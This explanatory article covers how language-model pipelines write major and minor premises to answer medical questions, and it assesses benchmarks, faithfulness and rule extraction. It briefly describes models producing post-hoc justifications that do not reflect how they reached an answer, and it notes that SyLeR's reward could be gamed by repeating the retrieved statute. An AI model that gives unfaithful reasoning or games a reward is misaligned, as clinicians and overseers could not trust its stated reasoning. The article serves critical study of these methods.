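# Major and minor premises in medical reasoning by language models: how the method works and whether it makes answers more reliable

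## Syllogisms, clinical questions and what counts as a reliable answer

A syllogism is an argument that applies a general statement to a particular case. Some researchers use this form to organise how a language model answers medical questions. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write replies to questions. Before answering, the model writes down the medical rules that seem relevant and the facts about the patient that make them apply, then combines them into conclusions. A system that works this way is called a premise pipeline. Writing out these steps might make the answers correct more often, or only easier to read.

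Metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, gives a simple case. The kidneys clear it from the body, so before prescribing it a doctor looks at the patient's eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), a measure of how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Lower is worse. The argument runs:

1. Metformin is contraindicated (doctors should not give it) when eGFR is below 30.
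2. This patient's eGFR is 25.
3. So metformin is contraindicated for this patient.

Line 1 is the major premise, a general medical rule. Line 2 is the minor premise, a fact about this patient that brings the case under the rule. Line 3 is the conclusion. In symbols, with *a* for the patient:

∀x (eGFR(x) < 30 → Contraindicated(x)), eGFR(a) = 25 ⊢ Contraindicated(a)

The symbols bring out a small step that a doctor takes without noticing, which is that 25 is less than 30.

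An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid inference can still have false premises. A valid inference with true premises is sound, and its conclusion is always true.

Suppose someone misremembers the cut-off as 60 and reasons that metformin is contraindicated when eGFR is below 60, this patient's eGFR is 45, and so metformin is contraindicated for this patient. The inference is valid, but the conclusion is false because the cut-off is wrong. A doctor might lower the dose at 45, but an eGFR at that level does not rule out the drug. The conclusion can also be false when the rule is correct but someone miscopies the patient's eGFR from the laboratory report as 25 instead of 52. The inference is again valid, and the patient misses out on a drug she could have had. Catching the wrong cut-off requires knowledge of metformin, while the swapped digits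 can be caught by checking the laboratory report.

A false premise can also lead to a true conclusion. Applying the false cut-off of 60 to a patient whose eGFR is 25 gives the right answer. A grader who checks only conclusions will mark it correct and miss the false rule, which would give a wrong answer for a patient with an eGFR of 45.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

The metformin argument is a deduction, but doctors often reason in other ways. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce that sorts inferences by how they arrange a rule, a case and a result. Deduction, as in the metformin argument, goes from a rule and a case to a result.

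Induction infers a rule from cases and their results. For example, a hospital might review its records, find that patients with very poor kidney function who took metformin developed a dangerous build-up of lactic acid more often than other patients, and conclude that the drug is unsafe below a certain eGFR. More records could overturn that conclusion.

Abduction is reasoning from a rule and a result back to a case that would explain the result. For example, a patient on metformin arrives breathing fast, with high blood lactate. Accumulated metformin or sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, would explain this. The doctor picks the most likely explanation and orders tests, but may be wrong even though every premise was true.

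A shaky inference can easily be presented as a deduction. Peng and colleagues illustrate deduction with the rule that high fever indicates infection. They apply it to a patient with a fever of 39°C and treat the conclusion that the patient is infected as certain. The inference is valid, but the argument is not sound because the rule is not universally true. Heatstroke and some drug reactions also cause high fever, and most medical rules have such exceptions.

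A medical example in *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of how medical language models reason, has a different problem. Its major premise is missing. A patient feels sick, has blurred vision and has raised pressure inside the skull. A CT scan finds neither swelling nor bleeding, and from this Sim and Chen conclude that there is no brain aneurysm. The missing premise is that a scan without bleeding or swelling rules out an aneurysm, which is not true, because an aneurysm that has not burst may cause neither. Writing premises down helps because a gap like this is hard to see until someone has to fill it.

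In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe clinical work as a cycle of abduction, deduction and induction. Abduction proposes possible diagnoses, deduction works out what each would predict or which test would separate them, and induction weighs the accumulated evidence to find the most probable one. Their "induction" ends in a diagnosis for one patient, whereas Peirce's ends in a general rule. Under either meaning of induction, the syllogism covers only part of the cycle.

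The direction of a rule matters for exam questions, since many of them ask for the most likely cause of something. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 27-year-old man with pain on urination after unprotected sex, white blood cells in his urine and a negative urine culture. The correct option is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The supporting textbook passage describes what men with this infection tend to show, but the question requires reasoning from the findings to the disease. To put the answer into a syllogism, a model has to write a rule in that direction, roughly that a man with these findings most likely has chlamydia. All the difficulty is in getting this rule right, because the deduction from it is trivial.

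### Prompts, chains of thought and exam questions

A prompt is the text given to a language model, such as a question with instructions on how to answer it. Chain-of-thought is free-form, step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A prompt can ask for it, and developers now also train models to produce it at length. Sim and Chen point out that the intermediate steps can be wrong.

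A premise pipeline prompts the model for the same kind of writing in a stricter layout. In MedLA, one such system, the model writes each syllogism as a block of text in response to a prompt. The layout doesn't guarantee that the reasoning step is valid or that the premises are true.

Researchers mostly measure these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The best known in medicine is MedQA, which Jin and colleagues assembled from medical licensing exams and practice tests. Its English part has 12,723 questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones, and 1,273 of them form the test set. Guessing would score 25%, and the best method of 2020 scored 36.7%. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026 Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, became the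 first to score 100%. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* describes Darwin as a research preview open only to partner institutions and researchers. MedQA therefore no longer leaves room for improvement at the top. If a pipeline raises the MedQA score of a weak backbone model (the language model it runs on) by several points, the gain is weak evidence of what the same pipeline would do for a strong one.

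The MedQA answer key is not always reliable. Ren and colleagues found many questions that refer to an image the dataset does not include, and they cite earlier work that found wrong labels and ambiguous wording.

MedDDx is a smaller set of 1,769 four-option questions from *KGARevion* (2024), a paper on a different medical question-answering system. Its makers took questions with a single correct answer from an existing biomedical set and added as wrong options the three terms closest in meaning to that answer, according to an automatic measure of similarity. They also used the similarity scores to sort the questions into three difficulty tiers (Basic, Intermediate and Expert). "DDx" is short for differential diagnosis, the comparison of diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms, but none of the sample questions describes a patient. The Expert sample asks which gene or protein is active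 in the pericardium, the sac around the heart, but not in two regions of the thalamus, a part of the brain. The options are ADH1A, ADH1B, ADH1C and ADH4. The samples from the other two tiers ask for drugs that treat a pair of conditions. These questions therefore contain no patient fact that could serve as a minor premise. A high score on them shows that a system can tell similar biomedical terms apart, which is useful but different from applying a rule to a person.

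Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) designed *MedXpertQA* to be harder. They started with 37,543 questions, many from American specialty board exams. They removed questions that at least one AI model answered correctly on all four attempts, and used records of how people had answered to remove more of the easy ones. Licensed physicians reviewed the rest. The final set has 4,460 questions in 17 specialties, with ten options per question in the text-only part.

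In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. The models averaged 78% on MedQA and about 24% on MedXpertQA. These averages include both small and large models, so the best models scored well above them.

### Reliable, legible and faithful

A system is reliable if it gives correct answers at a high rate, including on cases unlike the test set. A single correct answer can't show this, and a high benchmark score is only partial evidence. Warner and colleagues found that some models, especially smaller ones, are sensitive to the order of the answer options, which has nothing to do with the patient.

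Hospital records are a harder test than exams. Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench from 1,000 real hospital admissions, and a model has to pick the missing medication or the right procedures from an incomplete record. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, did best of the models they tried, at 64%. MedGemma 4B, a small model with extra medical training, beat the general model it was built from on MedQA's exam questions, 60% to 46%. It lost to that model on MR-Bench, 27% to 37%, so choosing between the two by exam score would have meant picking the one that did worse on hospital records.

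An answer is legible if its layout lets a reader follow each step and identify any they disagree with. The three numbered lines about metformin are legible because a doctor who rejects the conclusion can say whether the cut-off or the laboratory value is wrong.

Stated reasoning is faithful if it influenced the answer it accompanies. Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to observe, because a made-up justification can read exactly like a real one. Sim and Chen make a related distinction between a reasoning outcome, which is the conclusion a system reaches, and reasoning behaviour, which is the flow of logic that leads to it. Accuracy scores measure outcomes and give little insight into how a model reached them.

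The properties come apart easily. Imagine three systems that decide whether patients may take metformin.

One system is reliable: it is right about nearly every patient, in new hospitals as well as familiar ones. After each verdict, it prints the same sentence about "overall clinical considerations". That sentence gives a reader nothing to check, and because the system adds it after reaching the verdict, it did not influence the verdict.

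Another system has learned a crude association between old age and poor kidney function, and it advises against metformin for almost everyone over 75. It then justifies the advice with a syllogism about eGFR. For an 80-year-old with an eGFR of 52, it writes that metformin is contraindicated below 60, that this patient is at 52, and that the drug is therefore contraindicated. The answer is legible, because a pharmacist would spot the false cut-off in seconds. But the system is often wrong, and correcting the cut-off would not change its conclusion, which was based on the patient's age.

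The last writes pages of abbreviations, abandoned sums and half-sentences. These notes are faithful, because it does compute its verdict from them, but nobody can follow them and the sums are often wrong.

### Better reasoning or better presentation

The argument for stating premises explicitly starts from the definition of soundness. If the premises are true, the inference is valid, and the final answer is its conclusion, then the answer must be right. So every wrong answer must come from a false rule, a false patient fact, an invalid inference, or a final answer that differs from the argument's conclusion, and a person or another program can check for each of these errors.

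Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MedLA*, claim two such advantages. A reader can trace a conclusion back to the premises that support it, and can compare two chains of reasoning to find the premise where they differ. They criticize earlier systems, in which several copies of a model debate a case, because the copies argue over conclusions and never address the rule they disagree about.

Writing out the premises may also help the model, because it produces text piece by piece and each new piece depends on the text before it. Comparing "eGFR 25" with "below 30" should be easier when the two are next to each other than when the 25 is buried in a long case history. This seems plausible, but it needs to be tested by measuring accuracy.

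A sceptic could accept most of this and still doubt that the premises do much to make answers more reliable. They usually come from the same model that would have answered without them, so if it learned the wrong cut-off in training, it will state that cut-off as a rule. The model may also settle on an answer before it writes any premise, since a multiple-choice exam lists the possible conclusions and a familiar-looking question may be enough to fix the choice. "Most likely cause" questions leave the most room for this, because the model has to make up the rule that links findings to disease and can choose one that leads to the option it was already going to pick. On this view, the premises neatly present an answer the model reached in another way. A reader might still find them useful, but they would not make the answer any more likely to be right.

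The two views predict different results if a researcher changes the eGFR in the written premises from 25 to 52, leaves the case history alone, and has the model finish its answer. If the answer depends on the premises, it should change to recommend metformin. If the case history had already determined the answer, it should stay the same. An unchanged answer is not conclusive, though, because a model that went back to the case history and corrected the altered figure would also give it.

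## How a pipeline turns a clinical question into premises and an answer

MedLA takes a question Q with a set of answer options and returns one of the options. It passes the question between several agents. Each agent is a call to the language model with its own fixed instructions, so one backbone model can fill every role. Ma and colleagues use a premise agent, a decompose agent, several medical agents and a credibility agent.

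The smallest unit is a node v, which holds one syllogism:

v: p_maj ∧ p_min → C

Here p_maj is the major premise, p_min the minor premise and C the conclusion. When one syllogism's conclusion serves as a premise of another, an edge links their nodes. The linked nodes form a logic tree:

T = (V, E), with E ⊆ V × V

V is the set of nodes and E is the set of edges. An edge (v₁, v₂) means that v₂ depends on v₁, and the root node gives the final decision. Although the structure is called a tree, the formula allows loops, so it doesn't exclude circular reasoning.

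### From the question to a merged tree

The premise agent works first. It takes the question and produces two lists, the major premises P_maj and the minor premises P_min. In the formal description, it retrieves the rules from medical knowledge bases, but Ma and colleagues ran MedLA without external retrieval, so the rules came from the model itself.

The agent's prompt includes a short example. A 65-year-old man with hypertension (high blood pressure) has chest pain that radiates to his left arm, and the question is which diagnosis is most likely. The sample output gives two major premises:

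- Hypertension raises the risk of coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart.
- Pain spreading from the chest to the left arm is a sign of myocardial ischemia, a shortage of blood in the heart muscle.

It also gives three minor premises:

- The patient is 65.
- He has had hypertension.
- His chest pain spreads to the left arm.

The example stops there, without a diagnosis. Pairing the rule about hypertension with the matching fact gives node v₁, whose conclusion is that this man has a raised risk of coronary artery disease. Pairing the rule about pain with the matching fact gives v₂, whose conclusion is that he has a sign of myocardial ischemia. To reach a diagnosis, a later agent would have to add a node v₃ with a new rule, perhaps that a patient with both this risk and this sign most likely has acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart.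 The conclusions of v₁ and v₂ would together form the minor premise of v₃, so E = {(v₁, v₃), (v₂, v₃)}. The diagnosis would depend almost entirely on that new rule, which isn't among the extracted premises. Those premises do include the patient's age, but neither of the two rules uses it.

The decompose agent works by elimination, splitting the question into sub-questions S = {s₁, s₂, …}. If the chest-pain question offered a heart attack, acid reflux and a pulled muscle as options, the sub-questions would be about how plausible each one is. For a question without options, the agent first proposes possible answers and treats each as a hypothesis.

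Several medical agents then build trees in parallel. Agent j writes its whole tree in a single call to the model:

T_j = M_j(P_maj, P_min, S, T_other)

The inputs are the rules, the patient facts, the sub-questions and T_other, the trees that the other agents wrote in the previous round. T_other is empty in the first round.

The credibility agent rates every node in each tree high, medium or low. MedLA locks the high and medium nodes and keeps the low ones for discussion. Suppose a medical agent rejects acid reflux because its tree includes the rule that reflux never causes pain outside the chest, and the credibility agent rates that node low. The medical agents exchange trees and focus their discussion on the doubtful node, and the agent that wrote it can correct the rule or drop it. Each round produces a revised set of trees.

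Ma and colleagues offer a proof that this discussion ends. They represent each agent's conclusion as a number and assume that an agent that revises its tree moves toward the group's average:

C_j(t+1) = (1 − α_j) C_j(t) + α_j C̄(t)

Here t is the round, C̄ is the average and α_j, between 0 and 1, sets how far agent j moves. They also assume that the moves cancel out, so the average doesn't change. Each revising agent's distance from the average is then multiplied by 1 − α_j, so the variance of the conclusions falls in every round with a revision. The number of possible trees is finite and the variance can't return to an earlier value, so the revisions must eventually stop.

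These assumptions fit exam questions badly. Diagnoses can't be averaged, and if they could be, the average would shift whenever only one agent revised its conclusion in a round, which the proof doesn't allow. Even if the assumptions held, the agents could settle on a wrong answer.

In the last stage, MedLA merges the medical agents' trees into one, goes through its nodes and combines their conclusions into a final answer. Ma and colleagues give no formula for the merge, so it is unclear what should happen when two trees still contradict each other.

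### What the printed prompts ask for

Ma and colleagues also print the prompts, and these fit the formal description only in part.

| Agent | Formal description | Printed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Takes the question, returns rules and patient facts | Takes the question, returns two labelled lists |
| Decompose | Takes the question, returns sub-questions | Takes the question and options, returns the least likely option with a reason |
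| Medical | Takes rules, facts, sub-questions and other agents' trees, returns a logic tree | Takes a passage of reasoning, returns a table of its steps and their errors |
| Credibility | Takes a logic tree, returns a rating for each node | Takes a table of syllogisms, returns the table with ratings |

The mismatch between formal description and prompt is largest for the medical agent. Formally, the agent builds the tree, but its prompt tells it to act as a "professional medical logic checker" and take apart a finished passage of reasoning. For each step, the agent fills in a row with the subject, the object, the relation between them, a credibility rating, any error and a suggested correction. In the sample row, the step from fever to bacterial infection is rated weak, and the suggested correction is to add that fever is non-specific and can also come from a virus.

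The passage probably comes from the decompose agent. It is prompted to list the information in the question, then the relevant background knowledge, then its reasoning steps, and finally name an option to eliminate. In effect, this agent extracts its own premises. None of the other printed templates has a slot for the premise agent's two lists, the rules and the facts about the man with chest pain.

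In one sample tree, the question is which drugs are meant to affect genes or proteins connected with an enzyme called dITP diphosphatase, and the options are sodium citrate, citric acid, calcium citrate and ascorbic acid. Like other questions of this type, it doesn't involve a patient. The agent lists five pieces of background knowledge and three pieces of information from the question, then writes a table with one row per option. It eliminates sodium citrate on the grounds that it is a buffering salt not designed to act on enzymes, and keeps the other three because each could conceivably affect the enzyme indirectly. No row uses another row's conclusion, so this "tree" is four separate inferences and one elimination.

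The code that Ma and colleagues released matches the prompts more closely than the equations. Its documentation describes a set of elimination agents that each produce an answer and their reasoning. A logic agent then checks the reasoning for consistency and writes a report. If the elimination agents still disagree, they go through further rounds, and a decision-making agent settles any remaining conflict. The sample command runs eight agents for three rounds.

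The order of these steps limits how the written premises can affect the answer. An agent lists knowledge and information before it eliminates an option, so they might influence its choice. The logic report comes after the agent has answered, so it can affect the result only through a later round or the final decision.

### Five stages with one model

*SR-FoT* is a simpler design that controls what the model sees much more tightly. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built it for general questions that require knowledge, and tested it on science, common-sense and reading-comprehension questions rather than medical ones. A single model answers five prompts in a row. The table applies these prompts to the question "Can this patient take metformin?", with the patient's case history as the context.

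| Stage | What the model sees | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain the question | Question, context | We need to know what rules out metformin and whether it applies here |
| 2. State a major premise | Question, context, explanation | Metformin is contraindicated when eGFR is below 30 |
| 3. Ask for the minor premise | Question, context, major premise | What is this patient's eGFR? |
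| 4. Answer that question | Stage 3 question, context | This patient's eGFR is 25 |
| 5. Draw the conclusion | Original question, both premises | Metformin is contraindicated for this patient |

In stage 4, the model's input no longer includes the original question. Wan and colleagues leave it out because the stage 3 question and the context already contain everything needed at that point, and they expect extra text to distract the model. Leaving it out may also make the model less likely to skew a value such as an eGFR toward the answer it already leans toward, because the input doesn't show what the value is for.

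That protection has gaps. In multiple-choice tasks, the context still includes the answer options, which are the possible conclusions. The stage 3 question can also reveal the original question. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the word that doesn't rhyme among "bib", "job" and "sob". The model's major premise is that rhyming words have similar ending sounds. Its stage 3 question, which word has a different ending sound from the others, just rephrases the original question. The minor premise it then writes, that "bib" has a different ending sound, is already the answer, so the final deduction only repeats it.

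When Wan and colleagues put the original question back into stage 4, accuracy on one set of 2,290 questions fell from 93.2% to 92.7%. The difference is about 11 questions, too few to show that hiding the original question matters much.

SR-FoT chooses a rule first and then looks for the fact required to apply it, whereas MedLA's premise agent lists every patient fact it finds. Looking only for the relevant fact keeps the argument short but makes the choice of rule more important. If the model started the chest-pain case with the rule about pain in the left arm, its stage 3 question would be about where the pain spreads. The man's hypertension might be left out of the argument entirely, because SR-FoT builds one syllogism and has no tree for combining several.

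A medical version would also need a change to the stage 2 prompt. The prompt requires the context to support the major premise, but case histories describe patients and rarely state the rules for treating them.

### Legal forerunners

MedLA's layout comes partly from law, where judges have long treated a statute as the major premise and the facts of the case as the minor premise. *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (Jiang and Yang, 2023) applied this form to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Its prompt explains the two premises, defines the conclusion as the judgment, and then gives the case with an instruction to reason in that form.

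In one of Jiang and Yang's examples, a defendant kicks a man to the ground and takes his phone by coercion. Told only to think step by step, the model treated the kick and the taking as separate acts and answered "theft and assault". With the legal syllogism prompt, it correctly answered "robbery". Jiang and Yang also found that stating the law first kept irrelevant facts out of the answer. In a theft case, the step-by-step answer had included the defendant's surrender to the police and given the verdict as "theft and surrender".

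The model still had to recall the law, and it sometimes made mistakes. In one major premise, it stated that negligently causing serious injury counts as intentional injury, which led to a wrong judgment. In another, it cited Article 266 of China's criminal law for robbery instead of Article 263, though the judgment was right. A reader can catch both mistakes by checking the premises against the statute.

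*An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SyLeR, a system that retrieves legal sources instead of relying on the model's recall. It searches 54,114 statutes and 435,579 court cases for the statute that best matches the user's question and three cases linked to that statute. The model builds its major premise from these sources and takes its minor premise from the question.

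Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to write in this form. First it learned from syllogisms that another model, GPT-4o, had written by working backward from known answers. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A response that wasn't a syllogism earned nothing. For the others, the reward was

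r = ½ sim(p_maj, l) + ½ · ⅓ Σ sim(p_maj, cᵢ) + sim(p_min, x) + rouge(ŷ, y)

The first two terms measure how similar the major premise is to the retrieved statute l and to the three cases cᵢ. The third compares the minor premise with the user's question x, and the last measures how much the wording of the conclusion ŷ overlaps with that of the reference answer y. No term depends on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A response could therefore earn a high reward by repeating the retrieved statute, restating the question and giving the right answer, even if the statute had no bearing on that answer.

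### Other medical systems that separate rules from patient facts

Several medical systems from 2026 also separate general rules from patient facts, but they differ in how they lay out the argument and in what applies the rules.

*From Answers to Arguments* (2026) replaces the two premises with a scheme from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The patient's findings are the data and the diagnosis is the claim. Two parts replace the major premise. The warrant explains through disease mechanisms why the findings support the diagnosis, and the backing gives the guideline or diagnostic criteria that justify the warrant. The scheme also includes a rebuttal, which is a ranked list of other possible diagnoses. In the chest-pain case, the rebuttal would include acid reflux, whereas a syllogism about ischemia has no part for listing alternatives.

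In that scheme, as in MedLA and SR-FoT, a language model still applies the rule to the patient. MedDEx gives this job to an ordinary program. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, describe three steps. A language model reads the clinical record and fills in values for a fixed list of conditions. The program then follows the guideline's decision graph:

O = R(s)

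Here s is the structured description of the patient, R is the program, and O is the set of decisions that the guideline permits. Finally, the model writes a treatment plan from the guideline text attached to those decisions. In lung cancer, for example, the model only collects the evidence about the tumour, lymph nodes and spread to other organs, and the program works out the stage.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the rule code, which Lu and colleagues reviewed and froze before testing. Because the program makes the decision, MedDEx needed only two model calls per case on one benchmark, while MedAgents, a system in which several agents discuss a case as specialists, needed about 21.

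Changing the eGFR from 25 to 52 is a clearer test when a program controls the steps, because a program that contains the metformin rule must then take a different branch. The final text is less certain to change, because the model that writes it can also see the original record.

Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, automated more of the rule-writing. NICE is the body that publishes clinical guidelines for England and Wales. Claude Opus 4.5 translated its guidance on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer in three steps: listing the medical terms, then defining the relations between them, then writing the rules. One rule reads:

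offer("pancreatic_protocol_ct") :- have("pancreatic_abnormalities"), not have("jaundice").

This means a doctor should offer a particular CT scan to a patient who has an abnormal pancreas and no jaundice. For each new patient, the model extracts only the facts that match a condition in some rule, and must state them in the rules' terms. A logic program called Clingo then derives the recommendations. The shared vocabulary settles the problem of matching "high blood pressure" in a case to "hypertension" in a rule, which MedLA leaves to the model. However, a fact that no rule mentions never reaches the program, even if a doctor would find it important.

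Clinical facts are often vague or missing, and other systems account for this. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes a system that writes findings as three-part records, such as "troponin, level, normal" (troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases). It adds weights to patient facts to express uncertainty and combines them with rules in the programming language Prolog. The language model then writes out the proof, using the facts, rules and weights that led to the diagnosis.

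Ver-Clin, the system in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026), sorts the conditions for using a guideline into strong, moderate and weak triggers, and separately lists the facts that rule the guideline out. If the case history does not show whether a condition is met, Ver-Clin records it as unresolved. It calls the language model only when the model's output could change whether the guideline applies. MedLA's premise agent lists only the facts stated in the question, so its output does not show when, for example, a troponin result is missing.

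The rules don't have to decide alone. In *GuideSkill* (2026), a language model first ranks the possible diagnoses for a patient. The system then runs a small program for each candidate disease, built from guidelines and refined on past cases, and combines the two results:

S(x, d) = α · s_LLM(x, d) + (1 − α) · s_skill(x, d)

Here x is the patient, d is a diagnosis, s_LLM is a score based on the model's ranking, and s_skill is the program's score. The weight α, which has no counterpart in MedLA, specifies how much the answer depends on the model's judgement and how much on the rules.

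*MedGuideX* (2026) instead trains a language model to apply the rules itself. It turns guideline recommendations into decision trees and then into short Python functions, and uses these to train the model. This may improve the model's answers, but there is no longer a separate program whose steps a reader could inspect.

A rule program can only apply rules that someone has prepared, so it is poorly suited to exam questions that cover all of medicine. Lu and colleagues point out that it is also only as reliable as the patient description it receives.

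## Extracting medical rules and patient facts, and the errors that enter there

A language model that reasons from premises it wrote itself depends on those premises as much as a rule-based program does. If it writes a false rule or a wrong patient fact, the error is already in the premises before it draws its first inference.

### Where the rules come from

A pipeline can take its major premises from the model's memory, look them up when a question arrives, or use rules that someone extracted from textbooks and guidelines beforehand.

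MedLA relies on the model's memory for medical rules, since Ma and colleagues ran it without the retrieval that its formal description mentions. The prompt tells the agent to extract the rules from the question, but exam questions rarely contain any. For example, the question about the man with chest pain does not state that pain spreading to the left arm is a sign of ischemia, so the model had to supply that rule.

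The model's memory covers all of medicine and needs no preparation. But a rule recalled this way has no source or date attached, so a reader who doubts it has to search for a source from scratch.

A system can retrieve the rule from medical guidelines, much as SyLeR retrieves statutes, or from a knowledge graph, a network of links between things such as drugs, diseases and proteins. A guideline passage usually includes the conditions attached to a rule, but a link in a graph is much shorter and might record that metformin is contraindicated in kidney failure without giving the eGFR cut-off.

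Retrieving medical text doesn't guarantee better answers. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, MedRAG, which adds retrieved medical text to the prompt of a 70-billion-parameter model, answered 48.7% of MedQA questions correctly. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from Meta, answered 56.3% correctly without retrieval. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of retrieval.

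Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ObGynLongBench*, had GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model, extract rules for pregnancy care in advance. The model went through textbooks and guidelines for points where a doctor has to make a decision, then turned each one into a structured rule. Each rule lists the situation that triggers it, the weeks of pregnancy in which it applies, the evidence it requires and the possible decisions. MedLA's premise agent, by contrast, writes only one line per rule. Because the longer format lists the required evidence, a program can search the patient's record for those items and detect when one is missing.

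Xiang and colleagues used their rules to write 1,500 test questions, and the models that took the test never saw the rules. Three resident doctors in obstetrics and gynecology checked the answer key for 100 of the questions against the patients' records. By majority vote, 96 answers were correct, one was wrong and three were uncertain. This is encouraging for rules extracted by a model, but several automatic checks had already removed cases where a rule fitted the patient badly. The doctors also judged the answers rather than the rules, so a false rule that happened to give the right answer would have passed.

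### How a rule goes wrong

Some rules are false, like the metformin cut-off of 60, and others are out of date. Until 2016, American drug labelling ruled out metformin for men whose blood creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, was 1.5 mg/dL or higher. The regulator then replaced this with a rule based on eGFR. A 40-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.6 has an eGFR of about 55, so he could not have been given the drug under the old rule but can be under the current one. A language model has learned from texts written before and after the change, so it could produce either rule.

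A rule can also be too broad, like the one that high fever indicates infection, or true but useless. For example, MedLA's rule that hypertension raises the risk of coronary artery disease doesn't help to choose between two heart conditions when hypertension makes both more likely. The premise agent's prompt encourages such rules because it asks for every relevant rule that "could apply".

The hardest rules to check are the ones a model makes up to support an answer option, because they tend to be too vague to disprove. MedLA's sample tree contains several such rules.

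### A sample tree taken apart

In the sample tree about drugs that affect the enzyme dITP diphosphatase, the agent eliminates sodium citrate and keeps the other three options. Its grounds for keeping them are roughly these:

- Calcium citrate: compounds that raise calcium inside cells switch on certain genes, and this indirectly influences the enzyme.
- Citric acid: substances from the cell's energy cycle may feed back on networks of metabolic genes, which gives a theoretical link to enzymes of this type.
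- Ascorbic acid (vitamin C): vitamins that assist enzymes can take part in reactions that alter gene activity.

None of these is evidence about dITP diphosphatase. The first assumes that a calcium salt raises the level of calcium inside cells, but cells actively keep that level very low. Even if it did rise, the agent gives no reason to think that the genes in question control this enzyme. The same kind of loose reasoning could justify keeping almost any substance on the list.

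The agent also applies two different tests, and its choice of which test to apply to which option determines what it eliminates. It eliminates sodium citrate because it wasn't designed to act on enzymes, which is equally true of vitamin C. It keeps the others because they could have an effect, a test that sodium citrate would also pass. According to DrugBank's *Sodium citrate*, a page in an online drug database, the citrate in this drug is an intermediate in the citric acid cycle, which is the same property that led the agent to keep citric acid. DrugBank's *Citric acid* describes citric acid as an additive in blood collection tubes, so the argument against sodium citrate (that it is a buffering and anticoagulant agent) applies nearly as well to citric acid.

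The list headed "information", which should hold the minor premises, is no better. Its first entry restates the task and its second repeats the answer options. The third states that the enzyme is part of a pathway that cleans up damaged building blocks of DNA, and that drugs acting on it usually come from research on those building blocks or on gene regulation. This is a general rule, so it is in the wrong list. It also counts against all four options, but the agent cites it as support for keeping three of them.

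Ma and colleagues print the reasoning twice, with small differences. In the second version, the agent cites the list of answer options instead of the general rule, but every conclusion stays the same, so the rule probably wasn't supporting the result.

One version also swaps the letters of two options. In the question, citric acid is B and ascorbic acid is D, but the table lists ascorbic acid as "B" and citric acid as "D". This does no harm in a round where both options are kept, but a later agent that decided to eliminate D and relied on the table would discard the wrong substance.

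Ma and colleagues don't give the correct answer, but it is probably citric acid. DrugBank lists the human form of the enzyme, under the name inosine triphosphate pyrophosphatase, as one of citric acid's targets, and the question resembles a lookup in such a database. This is an inference, since another option could have the same link. If it is right, the agent's elimination was correct, and a grader who checked only the outcome would have found no error.

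The link between citric acid and the enzyme is itself weakly supported. DrugBank lists its pharmacological action as unknown, and the only reference is a general article about the Protein Data Bank, an archive of three-dimensional protein structures. Citric acid appears in more than 1,400 of those structures. Laboratories often use citrate to grow protein crystals, so the entry may mean only that a citrate molecule was attached to the enzyme in one of them. Elsewhere on the page, DrugBank's curators acknowledge "a vague and elusive relationship between drug and target" for a bacterial protein. A knowledge graph that copied the links without the caveats would supply the premise "citric acid acts on dITP diphosphatase". That premise would look much better supported than the agent's guesses but would be no more useful to a doctor.

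### Patient facts that go missing or change

Extracting the minor premises from an exam question is fairly easy because the question's writer has already selected the relevant facts. A hospital record contains everything anyone wrote down, and a premise extracted from it can be wrong, as happens in pregnancy care.

The pipeline may leave out a decisive fact. Group B streptococcus is a bacterium that can infect a baby during birth, and doctors usually test for it with a swab at 36 or 37 weeks. But if the bacterium was found in the mother's urine early in pregnancy, that alone is a reason to give antibiotics during labour. A model that gives more weight to recent visits can miss that early urine result.

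A model may copy a value correctly but attach it to the wrong date. High blood pressure that first appears after 20 weeks points to a disorder of the pregnancy, whereas the same reading at 12 weeks suggests that the woman already had high blood pressure. If the model misdates the reading, the minor premise "Her blood pressure is 150/95" can be true and still lead to the wrong diagnosis.

Other facts are missing from the record. Doctors who suspect intrahepatic cholestasis of pregnancy, a liver condition, have to consider itching together with bile acids, liver enzymes and the week of pregnancy. If nobody wrote down whether the patient itches, the record doesn't support the premise that she has no itching. Ver-Clin would mark the point as unresolved, but SR-FoT has no such category. Wan and colleagues instruct the model to answer the minor-premise question only from the context. This helps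 prevent invented laboratory values, but their prompt doesn't cover cases where the context has no answer.

### Finding the deciding fact in a long record

Xiang and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to find the patient facts itself. Their 1,500 questions come from the records of 976 pregnant patients at one hospital. Each question concerns a decision at a particular moment, and the researchers removed everything recorded after that moment. The average record still held nearly 480 laboratory results, about 80 readings of vital signs such as blood pressure, 25 clinical notes, half a dozen ultrasound reports and a few medication entries.

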